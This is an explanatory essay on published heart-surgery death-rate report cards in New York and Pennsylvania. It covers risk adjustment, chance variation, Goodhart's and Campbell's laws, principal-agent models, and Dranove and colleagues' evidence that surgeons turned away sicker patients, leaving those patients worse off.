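# Why metrics optimised by institutions diverge from social welfare: the case of published surgery death rates

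## What is a surgery report card, and how is the rating calculated?

A surgery report card is a published rating of a hospital or surgeon, based on how their patients fared. The best-known ones, which New York and Pennsylvania began publishing in the early 1990s, rate heart surgery by the share of patients who die after a bypass operation. Economists have studied these two programmes closely because they show a common problem in unusual detail: an organisation's rating improves while the people the rating was meant to protect do worse. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Is More Information Better?* that the two states' report cards left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

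The coronary arteries supply the heart muscle with blood. When one narrows, doctors can prescribe drugs, perform angioplasty, or operate. In angioplasty (called PTCA in older papers and PCI in newer ones), a cardiologist threads a thin tube, or catheter, to the blockage and inflates a balloon to open the artery, often leaving a small mesh tube called a stent. In bypass surgery (coronary artery bypass grafting, or CABG), a surgeon uses a length of blood vessel to route blood around the blockage. Doctors typically recommend bypass surgery for severe or complex blockages that other methods cannot treat, according to the *Cardiac Procedures Report* (2025) from PHC4, an independent Pennsylvania state council. Most bypass operations are elective, so there is usually time to decide who should have one.

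Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* that patients often cannot assess a surgeon's technical skill, judgement or experience for themselves. A neighbour's good recovery is weak evidence of a surgeon's ability, since the great majority of bypass patients survive whoever operates.

Publication was meant to help patients find the better surgeons and hospitals, and to give providers a strong reason to improve. Dranove and colleagues add that many private insurers and large employers use the ratings when they choose hospitals and doctors for their networks, so a provider with a poor score can lose business. New York's programme also sends hospitals and doctors their own results so that they can look for faults in their care, an aim stated in the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*.

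### From Nightingale to New York

*Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007) traces the idea of comparing hospitals by their deaths to Florence Nightingale, who compared mortality among London hospitals after the Crimean War. She saw that a fair comparison had to allow for how ill patients were on admission, and that some hospitals discharged dying patients, whose deaths were then counted at another institution. In Boston, the surgeon Ernest Amory Codman opened his own hospital in 1911 and kept meticulous records of his patients' outcomes. He lost his post at Massachusetts General Hospital partly because he demanded that other hospitals publish their outcomes.

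Large-scale publication in the United States started in 1986, when the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, released hospital results for 17 broad groups of diagnoses and procedures. Critics complained that the figures adjusted too little for how ill patients were, and one of the institutions with a high death rate was a hospice. The agency suspended the releases in 1994.

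Heart surgeons concluded that public scrutiny was coming anyway and began building better data. Bypass surgery was the natural place to start because it was common and expensive, and because death is an outcome that needs no interpretation. Death rates also varied between hospitals much more than the researchers had expected. Among 7,596 New Yorkers who had open-heart surgery in the first half of 1989, hospital death rates ranged from 2.2% to 14.3% before any adjustment.

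New York set up its cardiac surgery registry that same year. In December 1990 the state's health department published raw and risk-adjusted bypass death rates for each hospital, and from 1992 it also published rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Several other states had some kind of report card by then, but they used discharge abstracts, the routine summaries that hospitals file for every stay. Dranove and colleagues stress that only New York and Pennsylvania had mandatory public reporting based on fuller clinical information, which is why researchers so often study report cards in these two states.

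### Who publishes now

New York's health department still names doctors in its releases, which cover bypass surgery, valve surgery and angioplasty by hospital and by physician. Northwell Health announced in *Northwell cardiac surgery, cardiology programs rank among New York’s best* that the edition for 2017 to 2019 cited individual doctors for superior outcomes.

Pennsylvania has moved away from rating individual surgeons. PHC4's *Cardiac Surgery in Pennsylvania* (2017) rated both surgeons and hospitals, but the council's recent editions rate hospitals. The newest edition uses data for 2023 and 2024 and covers deaths, readmissions and length of stay after six heart procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Pennsylvania Report Explores Cardiac Procedures, Inpatient and Outpatient Volume Data*. California's health-data department also reports bypass results by hospital,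 and HCAI (2025) documents the 2023 figures.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) runs a national scheme alongside the state ones. Since January 2011 it has published bypass ratings for hospitals and surgical groups that volunteer. It awards one, two or three stars based on a composite of survival, freedom from major complications, use of a particular chest artery as the graft, and use of all the recommended medicines around the operation.

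Britain went furthest towards naming individuals and then turned back. Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues (2019), in *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, describe how *The Guardian* obtained some clinical results in 2006 under freedom-of-information law, how a regulator and the surgeons' own society published results for hospital units by 2007, and how participation became mandatory across ten specialties in 2013, with death rates for named heart surgeons. That society now publishes results for hospital units only, and SCTS's *Unit and Outcome Data* is explicit that figures for individual surgeons have stopped. (Leivaditis and colleagues still list the United Kingdom among the countries that name surgeons, which appears to be out of date.)

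### From patient records to a rating

A raw death rate would make surgeons who take the hardest cases look worse than they are. SCTS's *Outcome Data* gives the example of an experienced surgeon who is referred older, sicker patients, while a newly qualified colleague gets straightforward cases. The experienced surgeon may well have more deaths and still be the better operator. Risk adjustment is an attempt to correct for this using whatever patient characteristics are on record.

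It begins with the record. For each patient the hospital notes the facts that bear on the danger of the operation, such as age, diabetes, heart failure or lung disease. Analysts then take all the patients in the state and fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes that either happen or do not. For a patient with characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on, the predicted probability of death is

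p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The data determine the constant a and the weights b. In an invented example where a is −4.5, a patient with no risk factors has a predicted risk of 1.1%. If the weights are 0.7 for being over 75 and 0.9 for heart failure, a patient with both has a predicted risk of 5.2%.

The rest is arithmetic. Normand and Shahian give the usual recipe: add up the predicted probabilities for all of a surgeon's patients, which yields the number of deaths to expect if those patients had fared as similar patients do across the state. Divide the actual deaths by that number to get the observed-to-expected ratio, and multiply by the state's overall death rate:

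risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × state rate

If 4 of a surgeon's patients die where the model predicts 5 deaths, and 3% of bypass patients die statewide, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 4/5 × 3% = 2.4%.

The adjustment can give two surgeons with the same raw death rate very different adjusted rates. Suppose each does 100 operations and loses three patients. The first has 90 patients at the 1.1% risk above and 10 at the 5.2% risk, so the model predicts about 1.5 deaths and the adjusted rate is near 6%. The second has 50 patients at each risk, so the model predicts about 3.2 deaths and the adjusted rate is a little over 2.8%.

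New York's statewide death rate for bypass operations in 2015 was 1.56%, or 130 deaths in 8,356 operations, according to a table in *Comparative clinical outcomes and mortality risk in coronary artery bypass grafting* (Faizabadi, Farshid and colleagues, 2025).

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Observed rate (%) | Expected rate (%) | Risk-adjusted rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
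| NYP-Columbia | 387 | 8 | 2.07 | 2.06 | 1.56 | 0.67 to 3.08 |
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14 | 2.28 | 2.14 | 0.92 to 4.22 |
| Arnot Ogden | 80 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.03 to 13.16 |
| Montefiore-Moses | 176 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 2.61 |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67 | 2.06 | 12.60 | 4.60 to 27.43 |

Columbia's raw death rate was well above the state's, but its patients were sicker than average, and adjusting for this brought its rate exactly to the state figure. Arnot Ogden's raw rate was below the state's, but its patients were unusually healthy, so its adjusted rate was above the state's.

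The expected figure depends on which factors the model includes, and that choice is partly a judgement about fairness. Normand and Shahian accept a patient's sex as a factor in bypass surgery, since women tend to have smaller vessels that are harder to graft. They object to income and similar measures, and are wary of race, because adjusting for these can hide a hospital that treats poor or minority patients badly. PHC4 still includes race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status in its formula. A model can also mistakenly count a complication as a prior illness. If poor care gives a patient pneumonia and the model treats the pneumonia as a risk factor, the hospital's expected death rate rises and its rating looks better than it should.

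The second caution is against comparing two hospitals' adjusted rates directly, as a patient choosing between them would like to do. STS advises against this unless the hospitals treat similar people, because each hospital's expected deaths are calculated from its own patients. The ratio therefore compares the hospital with a statewide standard for people like those, and does not show how it would do with another hospital's patients.

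### How much of a rating is luck

Deaths after bypass surgery are rare, and a single surgeon does not operate on very many people. A surgeon's true death rate, p, is the rate they would have over an endless career with the same sort of patients. In any batch of n operations, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate is 3% and the surgeon performs 100 operations, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points, more than half the true rate.

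Such a surgeon will have no deaths in about 5% of batches of 100 operations and six or more in about 8%, with no change in skill. Each death moves the observed rate by one percentage point, which is easily enough to reorder a ranking in which most surgeons have similar rates. The surgeon would need nearly 1,200 operations to bring the standard deviation of the observed rate down to half a percentage point.

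In the table, for example, Arnot Ogden had one death in 80 operations and the ninth-highest adjusted rate of the 38 hospitals that did bypass surgery in New York that year. If that patient had lived, the hospital would have tied for the lowest rate.

Safer surgery makes the problem worse, because chance variation grows relative to the death rate as the rate falls. In Pennsylvania in 2022 and 2023, 1.3% of bypass patients died in hospital, according to PHC4. At that rate, the standard deviation over 100 operations is about 1.1 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. Hospitals have more cases than individual surgeons do, but not always many more. Among hospitals that received a rating, the two-year count ranged from 17 operations to 732. With average patients, the hospital with 17 would expect about 0.2 deaths.

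The publishers take this into account. PHC4 withholds results for hospitals with fewer than five cases. For the rest, it prints a symbol showing whether the rate was significantly lower than expected, significantly higher, or neither. STS pools three years of operations and gives a range around each score. As a result, most providers fall in the middle category. Of the 38 New York hospitals in 2015, only the one in Brooklyn had a bypass death rate that differed significantly from the state's. In the STS ratings for the period ending in December 2022, 70.2% of the programmes scored for bypass surgery got two stars, 19.4% got three and 10.4% got one, according to Baptist Health's *STS Criteria*.

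Even a significant result can be due to chance when analysts test many people at once. New York evaluated more than 140 surgeons for 2013 to 2015, and only one had a significantly low death rate for bypass surgery alone, with no deaths in 259 operations, according to a news item, Innovate LI's *DOH*. That surgeon may be excellent, but an average surgeon, with a death rate of 1.56%, would have no deaths in 259 operations about 1.7% of the time. Among 140 average surgeons with caseloads that size, about two would be expected to have such a record by chance. SCTS warns hospital managers that a statistical alert about bad results may also be due to chance alone, and that they should expect some false alarms.

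Dranove and colleagues argue that a few unlucky deaths can put a provider at the bottom of the rankings and do catastrophic damage to its reputation, and that equally good luck brings no comparable gain.

### What the number stands for

Patients want a report card to help them find a surgeon who will serve them well, but nobody can measure that directly. The risk-adjusted death rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. It is a respectable proxy. Death matters more to patients than most things a hospital could count, and investigators who visited hospitals for US military veterans found differences in care that matched the statistical ratings, though Normand and Shahian knew of few other studies that had checked. The obvious alternative, the number of operations a hospital performs, has only a fairly weak relationship with results in bypass surgery.

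A proxy becomes a target when rewards, penalties or reputation depend on it. New York's death rate was only a proxy while it was kept in the registry. Its publication in December 1990 made it a target too, because surgeons then had a reason to care about the figure beyond their concern for their patients. The rate fell afterwards, though how much of the fall was due to publication is disputed.

Social welfare is the good done to everyone affected, minus the cost. Here that means the health of all patients who might need treatment, weighed against the cost of treating them. The definition includes cost because money spent on one patient's surgery can't be spent on another's care. Dranove and colleagues note that a fall in deaths may not be worthwhile if it is very expensive.

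The surgical death rate doesn't measure cost, and it covers only patients who had the operation. In 1994, only 16% of elderly Americans with a heart attack went on to have bypass surgery. The rate excludes the other 84%, whether they recovered on drugs, had an angioplasty, or would have benefited from an operation that no surgeon offered. Risk adjustment doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for differences among patients who had surgery. If a surgeon turns down a patient who then dies without surgery, the death doesn't count in any surgeon's bypass rate.

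## How can a better score go together with more deaths?

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by refusing the patients who are most likely to die. If the refused patients needed the operation, more of them die than would have died in surgery, but the published rate still falls.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A surgeon has 100 patients who are candidates for a bypass, and the hospital has recorded all of them as diabetic. The state's model gives a diabetic patient a 4% chance of dying in surgery. The record doesn't include how advanced the diabetes is, but the surgeon has examined the patients and can tell that 20 are severe cases and 80 are mild. Severe patients have a 12% chance of dying in surgery and a 25% chance of dying without it. Mild patients have a 2% chance of dying in surgery. (The surgeon operates on the mild patients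 in every version below, so their risk without surgery doesn't matter here.)

If the surgeon operates on everybody, on average 2.4 of the 20 severe patients die (12%) and 1.6 of the 80 mild ones (2%), for a total of 4.0 deaths. The model also predicts 4.0, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.

Suppose the surgeon refuses the severe patients. Of the 80 mild patients, 1.6 die. The model still assigns each of them the 4% risk of an average diabetic, so it predicts 3.2 deaths, and the ratio drops to 0.5, which would make the surgeon look outstanding. But 5 of the 20 refused patients die without an operation, so deaths among all 100 rise to 6.6.

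Getting better at surgery would improve the score less. A surgeon who accepted all 100 patients and cut each one's risk of dying in surgery by a quarter would have 3.0 deaths and a ratio of 0.75.

| What the surgeon does | Operations | Deaths in surgery | Expected deaths | Ratio | Deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Operates on everyone, with a quarter less risk | 100 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
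| Refuses the 20 severe patients | 80 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 6.6 |

The score doesn't depend on the 25% chance that a severe patient dies without surgery. If that chance were only 5%, refusing these patients would be the right decision: one of the 20 would die instead of 2.4, and total deaths would fall to 2.6. The ratio would still be 0.5, so someone who sees only the ratio can't tell whether refusing the 20 patients lowered or raised the number of deaths.

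The advantage disappears once every surgeon does the same thing, because analysts fit the model to the operations surgeons perform. If all surgeons in the state refused severe diabetics, only mild ones would remain in the data, and the predicted risk for a diabetic would fall to 2%. Each surgeon would have 1.6 deaths against 1.6 expected, a ratio of 1 again. The statewide death rate for diabetic bypass patients would halve, but deaths among all diabetic candidates would rise by two-thirds. Refusing patients would no longer improve anyone's ratio, but the first surgeon to go back to accepting everyone would have 4.0 deaths against 2.0 expected, a ratio of 2.

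All of this depends on surgeons knowing something about a patient's risk that the model leaves out. Dranove and colleagues think this is likely even with the most detailed clinical database. One of their examples is diabetes. A hospital can record it accurately, but doctors who treat the more complex cases will still tend to have worse measured results.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the slogan

People often sum up this kind of problem with the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", or Goodhart's law. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England, but he was writing about the money supply and didn't write that sentence.

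In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. That amount can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other disturbances could have explained some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the totals that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. He meant the remark as a throwaway joke, and says he based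 it on limited observation without deeper analysis.

The breakdown happened partly because banks could adapt. McIntyre (2000) repeats an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, a bank can offer customers another that does the same job but falls outside the official definition. Goodhart adds that authorities who notice this manipulation may choose not to act, because they want to show that they have met the target they announced.

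The American psychologist Donald Campbell had already presented a related idea in Hungary in May 1974, in a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper on evaluating social programmes in the United States. He writes in the journal reprint that the more people use a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the likelier it is that using the number will damage the work it was supposed to track (Campbell, 2011). Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, quote an earlier warning he gave, in 1969, about politically motivated changes in record keeping.

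Campbell claims both that the number becomes less trustworthy and that the work itself gets worse. He illustrates both with police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Police can improve the rate by not recording a complaint until they have solved the crime, which makes the number misleading. They can also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably didn't commit, which makes the justice system worse at its job.

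Campbell's closest parallel to heart surgery is an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a tactic called "creaming". He admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, though the cases come from many fields, including Soviet factories and American schools. Report cards on named surgeons go against his advice to researchers, which was to evaluate programmes and policies but refuse to evaluate individual people. He thought refusing was morally right, and also prudent because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation.

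Two decades later, in a 1996 essay on accountability, Keith Hoskin extended Goodhart's remark to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audits of British universities, and gave the law its popular wording. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes that she was discussing examination performance. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that people have since interpreted the law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

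The slogan is too general to be much use for surgery. A published death rate could become somewhat less informative and still help patients, or it could lead surgeons to refuse patients who then die without the operation. The result depends on what surgeons can do to change the rate and how each action affects patients.

### Rewarded and unrewarded work

Economists call whoever sets a measure the principal and whoever is judged by it the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who have several tasks, some hard to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to teach the basic skills in the test and neglect things like curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

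A stripped-down version of the model shows how the opponents could be right. Suppose the agent puts effort t₁ into a task that the principal can measure and t₂ into one that the principal can't. Pay consists of a fixed amount β plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance, which is t₁ plus random noise with variance σ². The agent chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

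C is the burden of effort on the agent, which depends only on total effort. The last term is the burden of having pay that depends partly on luck, and r is how much the agent dislikes risk. If the agent moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, total effort and C stay the same, and pay goes up by α. In this simple version, any bonus above zero therefore gives the agent a reason to move every hour to the measured task.

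If the principal needs both tasks done, a fixed wage may be best, even when one task is easy to measure and the agent would respond strongly to a bonus for it. An agent who is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus then has no financial reason to neglect either task. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding one activity becomes less desirable as the other activities competing for the agent's time become harder to measure.

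For a surgeon, α can stand for the reputation and referrals that come with a good rating. The unmeasured work includes judging who would benefit from an operation and helping to look after patients who don't have surgery. Surgeons also care about their patients, so this work probably won't stop altogether. The model gives only the direction in which a rating shifts surgeons' effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the hard-to-measure ones into another. In heart care, one doctor would decide who needs surgery and another, whose death rate is published, would perform it. A surgeon who is free to turn down referrals does some of both jobs.

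### When a measure works as a target

A model that the economist George Baker published in 1992 fits the diabetes example better than the idea that the surgeon moves effort around. Refusing a patient takes hardly any effort, and the surgeon may work just as hard as before on everyone else. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's model, the agent responds to an imperfect proxy by putting effort into the wrong circumstances.

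Under Baker's condition, a measure works well as a target if the actions that improve it most also do the most for the goal. A past correlation between the measure and the goal isn't enough, because it reflects what people did before anyone rewarded the measure. Manheim (2018) gives a classroom example in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Students who sit near the front typically get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest students there, the relationship will probably disappear.

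The condition can be written as a formula. Suppose the agent sees what kind of situation has come up and then chooses an effort a, which costs ½a². Each unit of effort raises the measure by p and the goal by v, and both can differ from one situation to the next. With a bonus of b per unit of the measure, the agent chooses a = bp. Writing E for the average over situations, the average gain in welfare is

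b·E[vp] − ½b²·E[p²]

and the bonus that makes this largest is b = E[vp] / E[p²]. If v and p are large in the same situations, a strong bonus does a lot of good. If their product averages zero, the best bonus is zero, and if it averages less than zero, any bonus does harm. Suppose effort always raises the measure by 1, but raises the goal by 2 in half of all situations and by nothing in the other half. The best bonus is then 1, and it achieves only half of the welfare that an agent who cared directly about the goal would produce. Past correlation between the measure and the goal doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

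In the diabetes example, accepting a severe patient prevents 0.13 deaths on average, because surgery lowers the risk of death from 25% to 12%. It also adds 0.08 deaths above expectation to the surgeon's record, because the expected risk is only 4%. Accepting severe patients therefore reduces deaths but worsens the score, whereas improving surgical technique helps with both.

Before publication, surgeons had no score to protect, and the ratio may have been a very good guide to skill. An analyst who checked it against the best available evidence on quality could have found a close match and recommended publishing it. But the data would not have shown whether surgeons would refuse patients to protect a published rating, because no ratings had been published yet.

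### Three reasons to avoid sick patients

The most obvious reason to turn sick patients away is that the data don't fully capture how sick they are. Dranove and colleagues give two other reasons, which better data would do little to address.

Better data would reduce the problem of hidden severity. If the hospitals in the example recorded how advanced each patient's diabetes was, the model would predict a 12% risk of death for severe patients and 2% for mild ones. A surgeon who refused the severe patients would then have 1.6 deaths against 1.6 expected, so refusing them wouldn't improve the surgeon's score. Some of the problem would remain, because a doctor who has examined a patient usually knows something that isn't in the database.

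Even when the model is perfectly accurate, a weak surgeon has a reason to avoid sick patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good surgeon loses 1% of healthy patients and 6% of sick ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1.2% and 10%. The model predicts the average of the two surgeons, 1.1% for healthy patients and 8% for sick ones. If each operates on 50 healthy and 50 sick patients, the good surgeon's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.77 and the weak surgeon's is 1.23. If the weak surgeon operates only on healthy patients, the ratio improves to 1.09. The weak surgeon can then pass for an average one, because it would take more than 40,000 operations on healthy patients to distinguish so small an excess clearly from chance.

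This argument requires the gap between good and weak surgeons to be wider for sick patients. Dranove and colleagues cite circumstantial evidence for this, including a finding that sick patients are more willing to travel and pay for a high-quality provider. More detailed records wouldn't remove the incentive, because the model in this example is already accurate for every type of patient.

The remaining reason is fear of bad luck. Even if the model is right on average, a sick patient's outcome may be harder to predict. The variance of a single outcome is about 0.02 for a patient with a 2% risk and 0.11 for one with a 12% risk, more than five times as much. Surgeons who would lose more from an unlucky year than they would gain from a lucky one will prefer patients with predictable outcomes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this effect of risk is the term ½rα²σ², which grows with the variance.

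I would expect this to matter less for a ratio than for a simple count of unexpected deaths.

Sick patients also add more to the expected deaths, which makes the ratio steadier. Its standard deviation is 0.70 for 100 patients at a 2% risk, but 0.27 for 100 patients at a correctly predicted 12% risk. A run of patients who are sicker than their records show is therefore a greater threat to a surgeon's rating than sick patients as such. Better data would help with this, but no database would let anyone predict exactly who will die. Dranove and colleagues note that small samples make these incentive problems worse.

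### The case for publishing

Publication could also save lives by sending the sickest patients to the best surgeons. If the gap between good and weak surgeons is widest for sick patients, those patients have the most to gain from using a report card to choose a surgeon. The best surgeons also have less reason than weaker surgeons to turn them away.

When the two surgeons from the earlier example each operate on 50 healthy and 50 sick patients, 9.1 of the 200 die on average. Suppose the weak surgeon now refuses all 50 sick patients. If the good surgeon takes them, 3 of them die instead of 5, and total deaths fall to 7.1. If nobody operates on them and 25% die, that means 12.5 deaths, and the total rises to 16.6. The weak surgeon's ratio improves from 1.23 to 1.09 in both cases, although the effect on the patients depends on who, if anyone, operates on them.

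Some refused patients could have an angioplasty instead, and for them the loss might be small. But Dranove and colleagues also consider the possibility that hospitals become wary of sick patients in general and perform fewer angioplasties on them too, as well as fewer of the diagnostic catheterisations that go with these treatments. Surgeons may also have been operating on too many very sick patients before publication, as in the version of the diabetes example where severe patients do better without surgery. A shift towards healthier patients would then be an improvement.

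The strongest benefits of publishing death rates may take years to appear. In a theoretical paper, Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992) identified conditions under which quality report cards improve welfare in the long run when customers have imperfect information about price and quality. Some weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery, while others invest heavily in getting better at it. Refusing a risky patient takes much less time than either, so the harm could well come before the benefit.

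Dranove and colleagues conclude that the net effect is "theoretically indeterminate". It depends on how much publishing death rates changes which patients doctors select for surgery, and on how well doctors were choosing them beforehand. Neither can be determined from death rates among operated patients.

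## What did Dranove and his colleagues find in New York and Pennsylvania?

Dranove and colleagues followed patients who might have needed a bypass, whether or not they had one. They used hospitals' Medicare claims from 1987 to 1994 for patients aged 65 and over to identify 1,770,452 people admitted with a new heart attack and 967,882 who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgery death rates, deaths in the bypass group fell relative to the rest of the country. Deaths in the heart attack group did not, and more of those patients returned to hospital with heart failure, a condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood.

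### Why heart attack patients

Because a heart attack is an emergency, patients who don't die at once are generally admitted to a hospital, almost always the first one they reach. A surgeon worried about a rating can decline to operate on these patients but can't remove them from the heart attack data. Surgeons have more control over who is in the bypass group because they partly decide who gets the operation.

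This method only works if publication did not change the mix of heart attack patients. As a rough check, Dranove and colleagues looked at whether the rate of heart attacks among older people changed differently in the two states than elsewhere. The estimated effect was at most 1% of the usual rate.

Studying heart attack patients still leaves out most of the people who might need a bypass. In 1994 they had only about a quarter of the bypass operations on elderly Americans. The study has no record of what happened to other candidates whom surgeons refused. Dranove and colleagues answer that bypass surgery is an important treatment for heart attacks, and that a provider who is good at it is probably good at other heart treatments. A rating could then matter even to heart attack patients who never have the operation.

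### The comparison with other states

Across the country, the share of heart attack patients who died within a year fell from 40.2% in 1987 to 32.9% in 1994, while the share who had a bypass rose from 9.2% to 16.2%. A before-and-after comparison in New York alone would count this national trend as an effect of publication. Difference-in-differences accounts for the trend by subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in the two publishing states.

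Dranove and colleagues used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill the patient was, because Medicare claims are bills and contain little clinical detail. Among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the average cost fell from $4,850 in 1990 to $4,511 in 1994, a drop of 7.0%. It rose by 0.1% in all other states, so the difference-in-differences is −7.1 percentage points. Among heart attack patients, the average rose by 8.5% in the two states and by 9.4% elsewhere, a difference of only −0.9 points.

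The full analysis uses a regression, which does the same subtraction while allowing for other differences between patients:

Cₖₛₜ = Aₛ + Bₜ + g·Zₖₛₜ + p·Lₛₜ + eₖₛₜ

C is 1 if patient k, from state s, had a bypass within a year of a heart attack in year t, and 0 otherwise. Each state has its own constant A, so a state that always operates a lot doesn't distort the result. Each year has its own constant B, which removes the national trend. Z covers age, sex, race and rural residence, and e is the unexplained remainder. L is 1 for patients from a publishing state once publication has begun, and 0 for everyone else. The main estimate is p, the change in the probability of a bypass associated with publication. Replacing C with death, readmission or the logarithm of spending gives the effect on each of those.

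The number p measures the effect of publication only if nothing else caused New York and Pennsylvania to diverge from the other states at the same time.

A second version of the equation separates sicker patients from healthier ones by adding two terms:

q·wₖₛₜ + r·Lₛₜ·wₖₛₜ

Here w is 1 for the 29.2% of patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, called "sicker" below, and 0 for the rest, called "healthier". The effect of publication is p on healthier patients and p + r on sicker ones.

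Because New York named hospitals before it named surgeons, Dranove and colleagues ran the analysis once with New York starting in 1991 and Pennsylvania in 1993, and again with both starting in 1993. Each estimate below has its standard error in brackets, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move the estimate. As a rule of thumb, researchers take an estimate seriously if it is at least twice the size of its standard error.

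### Who had surgery

Surgeons in the two states moved towards healthier patients. Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery fell relative to other states, by 3.9% (1.5) using the earlier New York date and by 5.3% (1.1) using the later one. Their days in hospital that year fell by 3.7% (1.8) and 4.5% (1.5), respectively.

Heart attack patients did not become healthier. With the earlier date, they became slightly sicker, by 3.4% (1.5), which could have caused a few extra readmissions. If the share of patients with a previous hospital stay had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 29.2% to about 30.2%. Sicker patients are about 5 percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, so the rate for the whole group would have risen by about 0.05 points, a tenth of the rise that Dranove and colleagues found.

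Sicker patients also became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which the study defines as those with at least 20 full-time trainee doctors. Bypass patients' average previous spending fell by about 17% at other hospitals but barely changed at teaching hospitals. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals became about 14% sicker, although this estimate is only just twice its standard error and the figure for days in hospital isn't significant. The patients within each hospital also became more alike. This is some evidence for the benefit that supporters of publication had hoped for, that the sickest patients would go to the best hospitals. But this assumes that teaching hospitals are better, because the study didn't measure quality directly.

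The share of all heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.60 percentage points (0.21) or 0.91 points (0.44), depending on the start date, a sizeable change from a normal rate of 13.1%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, whose rate rose by 0.81 or 1.39 points. The rate for sicker patients hardly changed.

The share of sicker patients who had angioplasty, normally 8.8%, fell by 1.50 percentage points (0.45) in one estimate and 1.72 points (0.54) in another. The estimated fall for all patients is about as large but much less certain. If surgeons had simply passed their riskiest cases to cardiologists, angioplasty among sicker patients should have risen.

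Treatment also came later. The share of patients who had a bypass within a day of arriving fell by 0.78 points (0.29), from about 4.7%, and the share who had an angioplasty that quickly fell by 2.21 points (0.85), from about 6.9%. The share who had catheterisation, the test that locates the blockages, within the first day fell by 3.75 points (1.51), from about 24%, but the share who had it over the whole year did not change noticeably. Dranove and colleagues think the delays fit with doctors taking time to select patients and send them to suitable hospitals.

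### What happened to the patients

The table gives the effects within a year of the heart attack, in percentage points except for spending. Each figure for sicker patients is the sum p + r, and the paper gives standard errors for only some of these sums.

| | All patients, New York from 1991 | All patients, both from 1993 | Sicker patients, New York from 1991 | Sicker patients, both from 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
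| Bypass surgery | +0.60 (0.21) | +0.91 (0.44) | +0.16 | −0.13 |
| Angioplasty | −1.69 (1.22) | −1.22 (1.17) | −1.50 (0.45) | −1.72 (0.54) |
| Hospital spending (%) | +3.9 (1.1) | +4.0 (1.5) | +6.2 | +5.2 |
| Return with heart failure | +0.50 (0.10) | +0.54 (0.10) | +2.07 | +2.12 |
| Return with another heart attack | +0.02 (0.08) | +0.06 (0.07) | +0.40 | +0.41 |
| Death | +0.45 (0.32) | +0.45 (0.26) | +0.35 | +0.82 |

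Spending rose by about 4%, or roughly $750 a patient based on average national spending in 1994. Extra bypass operations could explain the increase among healthier patients. Spending also rose for sicker patients, even though they had fewer angioplasties and no increase in bypasses. Dranove and colleagues attribute that rise partly to the patients' complications.

The clearest harm was a rise of half a percentage point in the share of elderly heart attack patients who returned to hospital with heart failure. The two states had about 32,500 elderly heart attack patients in 1994, roughly 14% of the country's total, so the rise means about 160 more patients a year returning with heart failure. The study leaves out returns within 30 days of the first admission. Healthier patients did slightly better than before, by 0.20 points (0.08), but sicker patients did much worse.

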